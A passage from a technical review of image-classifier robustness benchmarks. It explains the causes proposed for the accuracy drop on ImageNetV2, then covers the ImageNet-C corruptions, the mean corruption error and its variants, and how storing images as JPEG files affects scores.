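| Jackknife | 4.6 | The remaining bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ |
| Fitted distributions | 3.6 (±1.5) | The chosen curves fit, and workers differ only by chance |

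Some workers tick images more freely than others, and Engstrom and colleagues say that allowing for this might explain more of the gap. They also point out that the original images have passed two groups of workers, one in 2010 to 2012 and one in 2018, while the new images have passed only the second. If the two groups had slightly different standards, the original images would be clearer examples of their classes, and a vote taken today could not fully measure the difference.

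All three corrections also use selection frequency to measure difficulty, but it captures difficulty only partly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that a ResNet-50 usually, but not always, does better on classes with higher selection frequencies. Nearly every worker may tick a photograph with several objects because the named object is there, while a classifier still has to guess which object the label names. Reweighting by selection frequency does little to account for the difficulty of such images.

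The correction also lowered the slope of new accuracy against old accuracy across models, from 1.13 (±0.05) to 1.01 (±0.09). The steeper slope had been part of the evidence against adaptive overfitting, but it may have come from the selection bias. A slope near 1 still gives no sign that later models overfitted more than earlier ones.

The correction doesn't raise any classifier's score on ImageNetV2, and the 8.1 points were lost through real mistakes on real photographs. But it shows that those mistakes come mostly from harder photographs, so they are poor evidence of how a classifier would do on new images as easy as the old ones.

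### Trained people on the same photographs

Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, who created ImageNetV2, do not appear to have answered this argument directly. All four co-wrote *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at the same conference as Engstrom's paper. Their paper doesn't discuss noise in the votes, but it tests whether the new images are harder for people who look carefully.

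Its authors first had to decide which answers were right, since many photographs show objects of several classes. Three of them reviewed every top prediction that 72 models made on 40,683 images, about half from the original validation set and half from the three versions of ImageNetV2. They marked 182,597 predictions as correct or incorrect, with help from a dog-show judge on difficult breeds. Multi-label accuracy accepts any answer they marked correct.

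Five authors then trained on other validation images and wrote a 400-page guide to the classes. They labelled 1,000 images from each set in shuffled order, choosing among all 1,000 classes. They spent a median of 26 seconds per image and about 36 hours each in total. The group also reviewed these answers, because the earlier review had covered only classes that a model had predicted. The table gives multi-label accuracy on these images, with drops computed before rounding.

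| Participant | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

All the models lost between 5 and 8 points, compared with 11 to 14 in top-1 accuracy, while no person lost as much as one point. FixRes and person D scored almost the same on the original images, but FixRes then lost six times as much, so the difference between models and people doesn't come from high scores leaving less room to fall.

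With 1,000 images per set, each person's drop is uncertain by about plus or minus two points, so the true human drop could be two or three points but is unlikely to be six. People A, B and C had reviewed the labels of these images, so they waited six months before the test to forget them. People D and E had never seen the images and show the same pattern. All five trained on original validation images and on none from ImageNetV2, which should have favoured the old set. They also judged answers by rules they had written themselves, which probably raises human accuracy on both sets. Shankar and colleagues do not specify which version of ImageNetV2 supplied the 1,000 test images. If some came from the easier versions, the models' drop on the matched-frequency version would be larger.

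A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict the 40-vote measurements, in which workers recognised the new images less often. A crowd worker scanning 48 pictures at once can miss a small or oddly placed object that a trained person finds in half a minute. The new images may be harder in a way that people can overcome with careful attention but current classifiers cannot. If so, Engstrom's correction explains where the difficulty came from, and the human results show that better classifiers could overcome it.

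### Counting photographs with several labels

A research group at Ghent University argues that the drop is mostly an artefact of allowing only one correct label per image. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, they tested 315 models, whose top-1 accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. When they accepted any valid label, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and it was below one point for 78 models. When they scored how many of an image's valid labels a model found, the gap was between 0 and 6 points. They attribute this to ImageNetV2 having a larger share of images with several valid labels, which they put at 48%, compared with 16% for the original set.

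Shankar and colleagues had found 30.0% and 34.4% in their samples of 1,000 images from each set. The Ghent group attribute the discrepancy to the smaller sample and to the unclear choice of ImageNetV2 version. Sample size doesn't fully explain it, though, because 1,000 images are enough to estimate a share to within about three percentage points. A more likely cause is that two teams used different methods to make the label lists behind the Ghent figures.

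For the original set, the Ghent group used the Reassessed Labels (ReaL) from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020). For ImageNetV2, they used labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024).

| | Original set (ReaL) | ImageNetV2 (Ghent labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate labels per image | 7.4 on average, from six models | 20, from one model |
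| Images that people checked | 24,889 of 50,000 | All 10,000 |
| Who decided | Five crowd workers per image | Two annotators per image, then one of five experienced annotators for 6,425 images |
| Images with no valid label | 3,163 (6.3%) | 129 (1.3%) |
| Images with several labels | 16% | 48% |

In the ReaL procedure, an image kept its original label without human review if all the models agreed with that label. This applied to half of the original set, so none of those images can count as having several labels. For example, a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball has one label if every model chose the dog, even though "tennis ball" is also a class. Among the images that people checked, about 29% had several objects or a class with a synonym. Workers also had to be 95% sure before accepting a label.

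In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to mark every object in 31,250 of the original validation images and showed them 20 candidate labels for each, much as the Ghent group had done for ImageNetV2. The annotators found several labels on 37.9% of the images, far more than 16%. Kisel and colleagues had left out most wild animals, so the share in the full set may be somewhat lower. Shankar and colleagues saw a similar effect. They counted several labels on 18.2% of the original images in their first review. Their final review covered the 2,000 images of the human test and added labels to 531 of them.

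Most of the Ghent group's 32-point difference therefore comes from using two different labelling methods. In the best like-for-like comparison, Shankar and colleagues applied the same rules to both sets and found a difference of 4.4 points, with a sampling error of about four points either way. ImageNetV2 probably has a few more images with several labels, though not three times as many, and this small excess is consistent with the view that its images are harder.

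This difference in labelling also weakens the comparison of accuracies. The Ghent labels favour the models on ImageNetV2, because longer lists of valid labels make it easier to be right. ReaL favours them on the original set, because it drops the 3,163 images for which raters confirmed no label, and these are probably among the hardest. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Shankar and colleagues used the same reviewers for both sets and measured a drop of 5 to 8 points, which is better evidence of how multi-label scoring affects the gap.

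The range of 0 to 11 points also reflects differences in the models tested. The Ghent group included the 100 best networks in a large public collection, many trained on far more data than ImageNet. Such networks tend to lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2, whichever way they are scored.

### How an average can shrink a gap

The range of 0 to 6 points comes from a new measure, "average subgroup multi-label accuracy". If an image has three valid labels, for example, the measure compares the model's three highest-scoring classes with those labels. It then averages the scores of images with the same number of labels, and takes the unweighted average of those group averages.

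The formula as printed scores agreement over all 1,000 classes. A model that mislabels an image with one correct label would be wrong about only two classes, the one it chose and the one it missed, and would score 99.8%. The paper's scores, such as 67% to 75% for the best models on an artificial test set, are far too low to come from this formula. The researchers presumably counted only the classes relevant to each image, as is common in multi-label work, but the printed definition doesn't make clear which version they used.

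Averaging the groups equally matters more. In the original set, 39,394 images have one label and 161 have five, yet both groups get the same weight. If a model lost ten points on ImageNetV2 images with one label and none on those with two to five, averaging the five groups equally would give a gap of two points. Weighting each group by its number of ImageNetV2 images would give a gap of about five.

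The study's results suggest that something like this happened. When the researchers accepted any valid label and compared images with the same number of labels, the median model did slightly better on ImageNetV2 for images with two or more labels. The loss must come mainly from single-label images, which are the majority in both sets but only one of several groups in the average. On the new measure, the median was lower on ImageNetV2 in most groups, so the average does not hide the gap completely. Scores on this measure can't be subtracted from the 11.7 points of top-1 accuracy, because the two count different things.

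The Ghent group conclude that models do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 on average. That goes further than their own analysis, where they acknowledge that a difference remains after accounting for the number of labels.

### Photographs in the style of Instagram

Another possibility is that the new photographs look different. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, a program that describes in words how two sets of images differ. VisDiff captions small random samples from each set and uses the language model GPT-4 to propose differences based on the captions. It then uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to rank the proposals by how well they separate the two full sets.

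The top description of how ImageNetV2 differs from the original validation set was "photos taken from Instagram". The paper suggests this may be because some ImageNetV2 photographs are newer. All the original photographs date from before 2012, while some in ImageNetV2 date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram grew from 50 million to 300 million users. Comparisons within single classes also hinted at this. ImageNetV2 has more people posing at dining tables, more hand-held computers showing apps such as Twitter and WhatsApp, and, because of the 2012 Olympics, more pictures of men's gymnastics under "horizontal bar".

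The photographs all came from Flickr, not Instagram, despite the description. Dunlap and colleagues did not test whether the Instagram-like images are the ones that models get wrong, but they found that two ResNets were less accurate on original images that show people. ResNet-50 scored 67.2% on images with a person and 70.0% on images without, and ResNet-101 scored 68.8% and 72.3%. This difference of about three points is too small to matter much here, because if the share of photographs with people were 20 percentage points higher in ImageNetV2, accuracy would fall by only about 0.6 of a point.

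The FixRes results also count against this explanation. The network was trained on a billion Instagram images and still lost 5.9 points in the comparison with people. Style may add a little to the drop, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that it is a main cause.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels in the original validation set lower the old scores, so on their own they would make the drop look smaller. Label errors could help explain the drop if they were more frequent in ImageNetV2, or if models had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns in training and this helped them more on the old images than on the new ones.

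Models learn the habits of ImageNet's labelling procedure. Beyer and colleagues studied classes whose objects often appear together. Photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked at random among the valid labels would score about 30% on that class, but two of the strongest models of the time scored 71.1% because they had learned which object ImageNet's label tends to name. Among the weaker half of the models Beyer and colleagues tested, each extra point of top-1 accuracy corresponded to 0.86 of a point of ReaL accuracy, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. They attribute part of the recent progress to overfitting to the labelling procedure.

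ImageNetV2 is poorly suited to detecting overfitting to ImageNet's way of labelling images, because it copies the labelling procedure. A model that has learned to predict "desktop computer" rather than "monitor" would probably gain from the habit on both sets. The linear relationship between accuracy on the two sets is therefore evidence against overfitting to the particular images, but only weak evidence about overfitting to the labelling.

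Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 625 ImageNet classes and found that 4.3% of the images show no ImageNet object, and that on another 9.6% the original label is not among the valid ones. With the new labels, EVA-02, the best network trained on ImageNet's labels in their comparison, lost 0.1 of a point. The SigLIP 2 models gained 3.0 to 3.5 points, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that answers in text, gained 6.0. Volkov and colleagues later relabelled all 1,000 classes and found similar gains of up to 1.2 points for networks trained on ImageNet labels and 5 to 6 points for models like GPT-4o. The original labels therefore understate the accuracy of models that were not trained on them. This may partly explain why the SigLIP 2 models lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2 than older networks, since less of their original score came from matching ImageNet's labelling habits.

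In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand the predictions of top models that were still counted as mistakes on the original set. Nearly half were valid labels missing from the answer key, and about 40% were mistakes that a human reviewer could easily recognise.

ImageNetV2 also has wrong labels, and they are concentrated among the images that models misclassify. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 models averaged 72% accuracy on the whole set but 23% on a subset screened for images that classifiers get wrong. Judged by the Ghent labels, 49% of the models' errors on that subset were on mislabelled images. Accuracy was 45% on the images in the subset whose labels were verified.

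Nobody has counted wrong labels in both sets on a large scale with the same annotators and rules, so the share of the drop caused by wrong labels is unknown. Shankar and colleagues come closest, because their reviewers corrected labels in both sets before computing multi-label accuracy. They found that the combination of correcting labels and accepting more than one per image removed about half of the drop.

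### The part without an explanation

The best estimate is that 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in ordinary top-1 accuracy remain unexplained, with a range from about two to about five. This estimate applies to models from 2020 or earlier. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the remainder might come from more bias in the workers' votes, a true difference between the sources of the photographs, or adaptive overfitting of the same size for every model. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that kind of overfitting either.

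Shankar and colleagues found that 5 to 8 points of the drop remain on multi-label accuracy, but they did not correct for selection frequency. Engstrom's team corrected for selection frequency but did not accept several labels per image. The two corrections cannot be added, because selection frequency accounts for about eight points and multi-label scoring for about five or six, which together exceed the whole drop. Both corrections must therefore affect some of the same images, such as a cluttered photograph in which workers overlook the named object and a model names another one. Applying both to the same models would show how much of the drop is left, which might be close to zero for some models.

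## Common corruptions at five severities

The ImageNetV2 photographs differ from the original ImageNet photographs in several ways, so researchers had to work out afterwards which differences mattered. ImageNet-C is easier to interpret because every test image is a copy of a known original with a known alteration. If a classifier recognises the original but not the altered copy, the alteration caused the error.

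### Fifteen kinds of damage

The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. Gaussian noise adds a separate random amount to every pixel value, producing grain like that in a photograph taken in poor light. Shot noise imitates the fluctuations that arise because light comes in discrete particles. Impulse noise pushes scattered pixel values to their minimum or maximum, as errors in stored bits can. The four blurs imitate an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera rushing towards the object. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and brightness, which varies with daylight. The digital group contains contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression, and elastic transformation, which stretches and squeezes small regions.

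The five severities run from barely visible to destructive. Some of the programs add random variation. For example, each photograph gets its own fog cloud. The full set has 75 × 50,000 = 3.75 million images but only 50,000 different photographs, so a wrong label in the original validation set recurs 75 times.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how a network copes with damage it has not seen in training, so they ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions. They allow training on ImageNet's training images, other datasets, cropped and mirrored images, and other distortions such as uniform noise. Anyone who does train on one of the 15 should say so. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Some later studies average over all 19, so their figures are not directly comparable with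 those for the standard 15.

An experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows why this rule is needed. The researchers trained Inception-v3 on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise. Its average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% under Gaussian noise, but fell from 45.2% to 39.0% under reduced contrast and from 60.0% to 54.0% under fog. The Gaussian noise result alone would greatly overstate how robust the network had become.

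### Pixelation, brightness and contrast

The software package YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the code that Hendrycks and Dietterich published. The adapted code handles image sizes and motion blur differently, but keeps one number per severity for each of these three corruptions. The table gives the numbers for images of ordinary ImageNet size, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Severity | Pixelation: share of the width kept | Brightness: amount added | Contrast: share of the difference from the average kept |
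|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Pixelation shrinks an image and then enlarges it to its original size. At severity 1, an image 224 pixels wide shrinks to 134, which leaves about 36% as many pixels. At severity 5 it shrinks to 56, so each new pixel is the average of a four-by-four block, and enlarging the image copies that average into all 16 places. The result has a sixteenth as many independent pixels as the original, and fine black and white stripes turn into even grey.

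The brightness program first rewrites each pixel's red, green and blue values as hue, saturation and value. Hue is the kind of colour, saturation is its purity, and value, $V$, is simply the largest of the three numbers. The program adds the amount $c$ from the table to $V$, cuts off anything above 1, and converts back. Since hue and saturation stay the same, this multiplies all three colours by the same factor:

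$$(R', G', B') = \frac{\min(V + c,\ 1)}{V}\,(R, G, B), \qquad V = \max(R, G, B).$$

Contrast works on each colour separately. The program computes the average $m$ of that colour over the whole image and moves every value $x$ towards it:

$$x' = m + c\,(x - m).$$

A brown pixel with red 0.6, green 0.4 and blue 0.2 (153, 102 and 51 in 8-bit format) has a $V$ of 0.6. Brightness severity 3 raises $V$ to 0.9, which multiplies all three values by 1.5. If the image's average red, green and blue are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, contrast severity 3 changes the pixel's original red value to 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.52. The table shows the pixel at all five severities.

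| Severity | After brightness (red, green, blue) | After contrast (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.47, 0.23 | 0.540, 0.430, 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.53, 0.27 | 0.530, 0.435, 0.340 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.520, 0.440, 0.360 |
| 4 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.510, 0.445, 0.380 |
| 5 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.505, 0.448, 0.390 |

The brightened pixel is the same at severities 4 and 5 because $V$ has already reached its limit. This cut-off causes most of the harm. At severity 5, pixels whose $V$ was below 0.5 keep their differences, but all others end at the maximum. A mid-grey of 0.6 and a near-white of 0.95 both become pure white, and no later processing can distinguish them.

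Reducing contrast squeezes the picture into a narrow range without cutting off any values. At severity 5, the 256 possible values of each colour shrink to a span of about 13 steps, and the brown pixel is less than three steps from the image's average in each colour. Stretching the values out again would recover much of the picture, except for what was lost to rounding. This probably helps explain why Hendrycks and Dietterich improved ResNet-50 a little by evening out the contrast of every image first and briefly retraining the network on such images.

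The brightness corruption only brightens images, and the contrast corruption only lowers contrast, although contrast in real photographs can also be too high. A good score on them is therefore no evidence that a network can handle underexposed pictures.

Severity is best read as a ranking within one corruption, because the levels aren't comparable across corruptions. AlexNet's error is 43.5% on the original images, but it averages 56.5% over the five brightness severities and 85.3% over the five contrast severities.

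### Corruption error

A classifier has 75 error rates on ImageNet-C, and Hendrycks and Dietterich combine them in two steps. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the classifier's top-1 error under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) adds up the five error rates for one corruption and divides by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the results over the 15 corruptions:

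$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c.$$

Papers usually give both as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also gives more weight to errors on corruptions that AlexNet handles better. AlexNet's error is 56.5% under brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise, so one extra percentage point of error raises the CE for brightness about 1.6 times as much as it raises the CE for impulse noise.

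A low mCE can come simply from a low error rate on ordinary images. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's error on the original images, $E_{\text{clean}}$, and compares only the losses:

$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

The relative mCE is its average over the 15 corruptions.

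Here is an invented case. Suppose AlexNet's five error rates under some corruption sum to 300, and ResNet-50's sum to 231. The clean errors are the real ones, 43.5 and 23.9. The corruption error is 231/300, or 77%. For the relative figure, subtract five times the clean error from each sum:

$$\frac{231 - 5 \times 23.9}{300 - 5 \times 43.5} = \frac{111.5}{82.5} \approx 1.35.$$

Under JPEG compression, ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 77 and a relative corruption error of 132. It makes 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on the compressed images, but the increase in its error rate from clean to compressed images is 32% larger than AlexNet's.

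### Why the two scores can disagree

A network's corruption error is below 100 whenever it makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the corrupted images. Its relative error is below 100 only if its lead over AlexNet is larger on the corrupted images than on the clean ones. In the invented case, ResNet-50 leads by 19.6 points on clean images but by only 13.8 points on corrupted ones, where AlexNet's average error is 60% and ResNet-50's is 46.2%.

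A more accurate network's lead can shrink under corruption because it has more correct answers to lose. AlexNet is right on 56.5% of clean images and ResNet-50 on 76.1%. In the invented case their accuracies fall to 40% and 53.8%, so each network keeps about 71% of its correct answers. Whenever both networks lose the same share of their correct answers, ResNet-50's relative error is about 135, the ratio of 76.1 to 56.5 as a percentage. This holds even if the corruption is so strong that both networks fail on every image.

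The relative score is also unstable when a corruption raises AlexNet's error only a little. JPEG compression raises it by 17.2 points, so each further point of error under that corruption adds almost 6 to a network's relative error. The small network SqueezeNet has a relative error of 229 under JPEG compression, which contributes 15 points to its relative mCE of 117.9.

### ResNet-50 in 2019

ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. The table breaks these down by corruption. The third column is AlexNet's error multiplied by the corruption error, so it is approximate.

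| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's average error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 73% | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 77% | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 62% | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 74% | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 61% | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 64% | 80 | 110 |
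| Snow | 86.7% | 68% | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7% | 62% | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54% | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 61% | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6% | 55% | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 55% | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 47% | 77 | 132 |

Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 is wrong on about 61% of the images and AlexNet on about 79%.

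From the relative scores, Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that the gains in mCE came mostly from better ordinary accuracy. This holds if losses are counted in percentage points. But the share of correct answers that a model keeps under corruption changes a lot, from about 37% for AlexNet to about 51% for ResNet-50. Neither measure is obviously the right one. *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models by the Structure of the Learned Feature-Space* (Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) measured robustness by this share and found similar values, 36% and 52%, over 19 corruptions.

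Some other networks of the time did better than ResNet-50 on both mCE and relative mCE. DenseNet-121, which passes each layer's output on to many later layers, has a slightly higher error on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), but an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8. The much larger ResNeXt-101 scored 62.2 and 80.1.

### Scores since 2019

Changes in training have lowered mCE further without changing the network. The project's own ranking of ResNet-50 models, last updated in 2022 and reproduced by ecosyste.ms, runs from an mCE of 76.7 for ordinary training down to 53.6 for a combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that train the network on pictures altered in many artificial ways. The combination's error on clean images is 24.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50's, so the improvement doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy. A model with an mCE of 53.6 still misclassifies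 roughly four in ten corrupted images.

Small differences in such rankings mean little, because two ResNet-50s can differ by several points even when neither was trained for robustness. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) reports an mCE of 80.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with different code. Patch Uniform, one method in the ranking, scores 74.3, only 2.4 points below the listed baseline. But its inventors started from a ResNet-50 at 80.6, so their method lowered mCE by 6.3 points.

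Larger networks and more training data also help. In tests by Ho and colleagues, DeiT-S, a transformer (a newer design than ResNet), classified 57.9% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 39.6% for ResNet-50. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, compared more than two hundred models on artificial changes such as noise, blur and JPEG artefacts. They called a model robust if it was at least 75% accurate on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy on the altered images. None met both criteria, and the best, an EfficientNet trained on 300 million images, kept 81.9%. Web images may contain similar damage, which makes the scores of models trained on them harder to interpret.

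*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the same formula to models that answer questions about pictures, using 49 corruptions and another reference model in place of AlexNet. The best model on one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-30B, has an mCE of 62.9, and the best on a harder set, InternVL3.5-14B, has an mCE of 85.0. These numbers can't be compared with ResNet-50's 76.7, because the tasks, corruptions and denominators all differ. The choice of score can also change the ranking. Models with high ordinary accuracy tend to have lower mCE, but some weaker models lose a smaller share of the benefit they get from seeing the image.

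### What the average hides

A classifier can have a low corruption error and still have a high error rate. ResNet-50's corruption error is lower for contrast (71) than for JPEG compression (77), but it misclassifies about 61% of low-contrast images and 47% of compressed ones. Its contrast score is lower only because AlexNet does so badly on low-contrast images.

Some of the 15 corruptions also overlap, so the benchmark has fewer than 15 separate tests. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) uses thirty networks, each trained on a single corruption, to measure how far robustness to one corruption goes together with robustness to another. The three kinds of noise overlap strongly, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, overlap significantly. The Inception-v3 network trained on Gaussian noise fits this pattern, as its accuracy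 rose by 28 points or more under shot noise and impulse noise, which were not in its training data.

Since mCE weights every corruption equally, a method that handles noise well improves three of the terms in the average. Halving ResNet-50's corruption errors for the three noises would lower its mCE by 8.2 points, while halving its corruption error for contrast would lower it by only 2.4 points.

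Because the test covers many kinds of corruption, it exposes remedies that help with one kind and harm the rest. When Hendrycks and Dietterich used a denoising program on each image before classifying it, ResNet-50's mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the program also smoothed away detail in images that had no noise.

Adding up the severities hides differences as well. The table gives top-1 accuracy from Ho and colleagues, averaged over 19 corruptions.

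| Network | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 35.9% | 25.4% | 18.9% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 60.1% | 49.8% | 40.1% | 28.9% | 18.8% |
| PolyNet | 81.0% | 68.0% | 58.9% | 49.9% | 38.2% | 26.3% |
| DeiT-S | 81.2% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 60.2% | 51.3% | 39.7% |

PolyNet and DeiT-S are nearly level on clean images, but DeiT-S leads by 4 points at severity 1 and by 13 at severity 5. The choice between them therefore matters little for slight corruption, such as from a dirty lens, but a lot for heavy corruption.

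ResNet-50's error is 62% of AlexNet's at severity 1 and 88% at severity 5, so most of its advantage is on mild corruptions. The corruption error adds up a model's error rates at the five severities before dividing by AlexNet's total, which gives more weight to the severities with the most errors. Based on AlexNet's average error rates here, severity 5 counts about 1.4 times as much as severity 1.

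The standard mCE includes severity 5, so part of every network's score may come from images that no classifier could be expected to recognise. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods that adjust a network's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, loses noticeable accuracy under Gaussian noise from severity 3 and under shot noise from severity 4.

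### How the files are stored

Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every image has some JPEG compression in addition to its named corruption. Researchers can also run the published code and pass each altered image straight to the network without saving it. The two methods give different scores, and the difference is sometimes large.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* tests an Inception-v3 network trained on Gaussian noise. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, the network scored 57% on uncompressed images generated by the code but 10% on the stored, compressed files. It identified one uncompressed image as a space shuttle with 99% confidence but classified the compressed version as a submarine, though people find the two versions hard to tell apart. Light compression removed most of the benefit of training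 on noise, even though the training noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, close to the 0.38 used at severity 5.

Networks with ordinary training also lose accuracy on the stored files. The table shows both Inception-v3 networks under reduced contrast.

| Contrast severity | Ordinary training, straight from the code | Ordinary training, stored files | Noise training, straight from the code | Noise training, stored files |
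|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2% | 62.5% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 63.4% | 55.6% | 60.6% | 57.3% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 42.0% | 47.6% | 42.4% |
| 4 | 30.7% | 16.2% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.1% |

Storing the images also changes whether noise training helps with mild loss of contrast. It hurts at every severity on images straight from the code, but helps slightly at severities 1 to 3 on the stored files. JPEG compression probably causes the large losses at severities 3 and 4, because it discards faint variation, which is most of what remains in a low-contrast picture.

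The project's page strongly recommends the stored files, because everyone then tests on identical images. Running the code produces new random noise each time, and results may depend on the software installed. The researchers who ran these comparisons could not get several of the corruptions to work on their own system. However, the stored files are JPEG-compressed, so a score for noise or contrast partly measures resistance to that compression. Both kinds of score are useful, but if one network is tested on the stored files and another on images straight from the code, their scores can differ by ten points or more for reasons unrelated to the networks.

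### Small changes from frame to frame

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built a companion test, ImageNet-P, for changes too small to count as damage. From each validation image they made sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of change, including noise, brightness, tilting, rotation and scaling. In one kind, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the classifier's first choice changes. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, where $x_j^{(i)}$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$ and $f$ is the classifier, it is

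$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f\big(x_j^{(i)}\big) \ne f\big(x_{j-1}^{(i)}\big)\right].$$

For noise, where the frames do not build on one another, the formula compares each frame with the clean first one instead. ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps when the picture slowly changed size. The score does not depend on the true label, so a classifier that gave the same wrong answer throughout would have a perfect score of zero. A classifier can also be less accurate than another under corruption but steadier. VGG-19, an older network, has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but changes its answers less often. Like mCE, the flip probability is an average and does not measure the worst case.

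## Whether corruption tests still show models something new

A high ImageNet-C score is evidence that a classifier can handle unfamiliar corruptions only if the test corruptions are new to it. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the 15 test corruptions does not cover training images that merely resemble those corruptions, or web photographs that were already blurred or heavily compressed. A low score is evidence of a weakness only if the corrupted images are still recognisable.

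### Training on lookalikes

The usual way to raise an ImageNet-C score is data augmentation, training a network on altered copies of its training images. It is still the dominant approach, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked whether augmentation works because the altered copies resemble the test images.

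In a first experiment on CIFAR-10, networks were trained on pictures with various alterations, not including motion blur, and then tested on motion blur. Geometric alterations such as shifts helped a great deal, while colour changes did not help at all. The training method blends several altered copies of a picture into one, and a blend of slightly shifted copies looks like a blur.

To measure such resemblance, Mintun's team used the last hidden layer of an ordinary trained network. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers that this layer produces for image $x$. They describe an alteration $t$ by the average change it causes,

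$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big].$$

An augmentation method can produce many different alterations. Its distance from a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest alteration in a sample $A$ of 100,000:

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\rVert.$$

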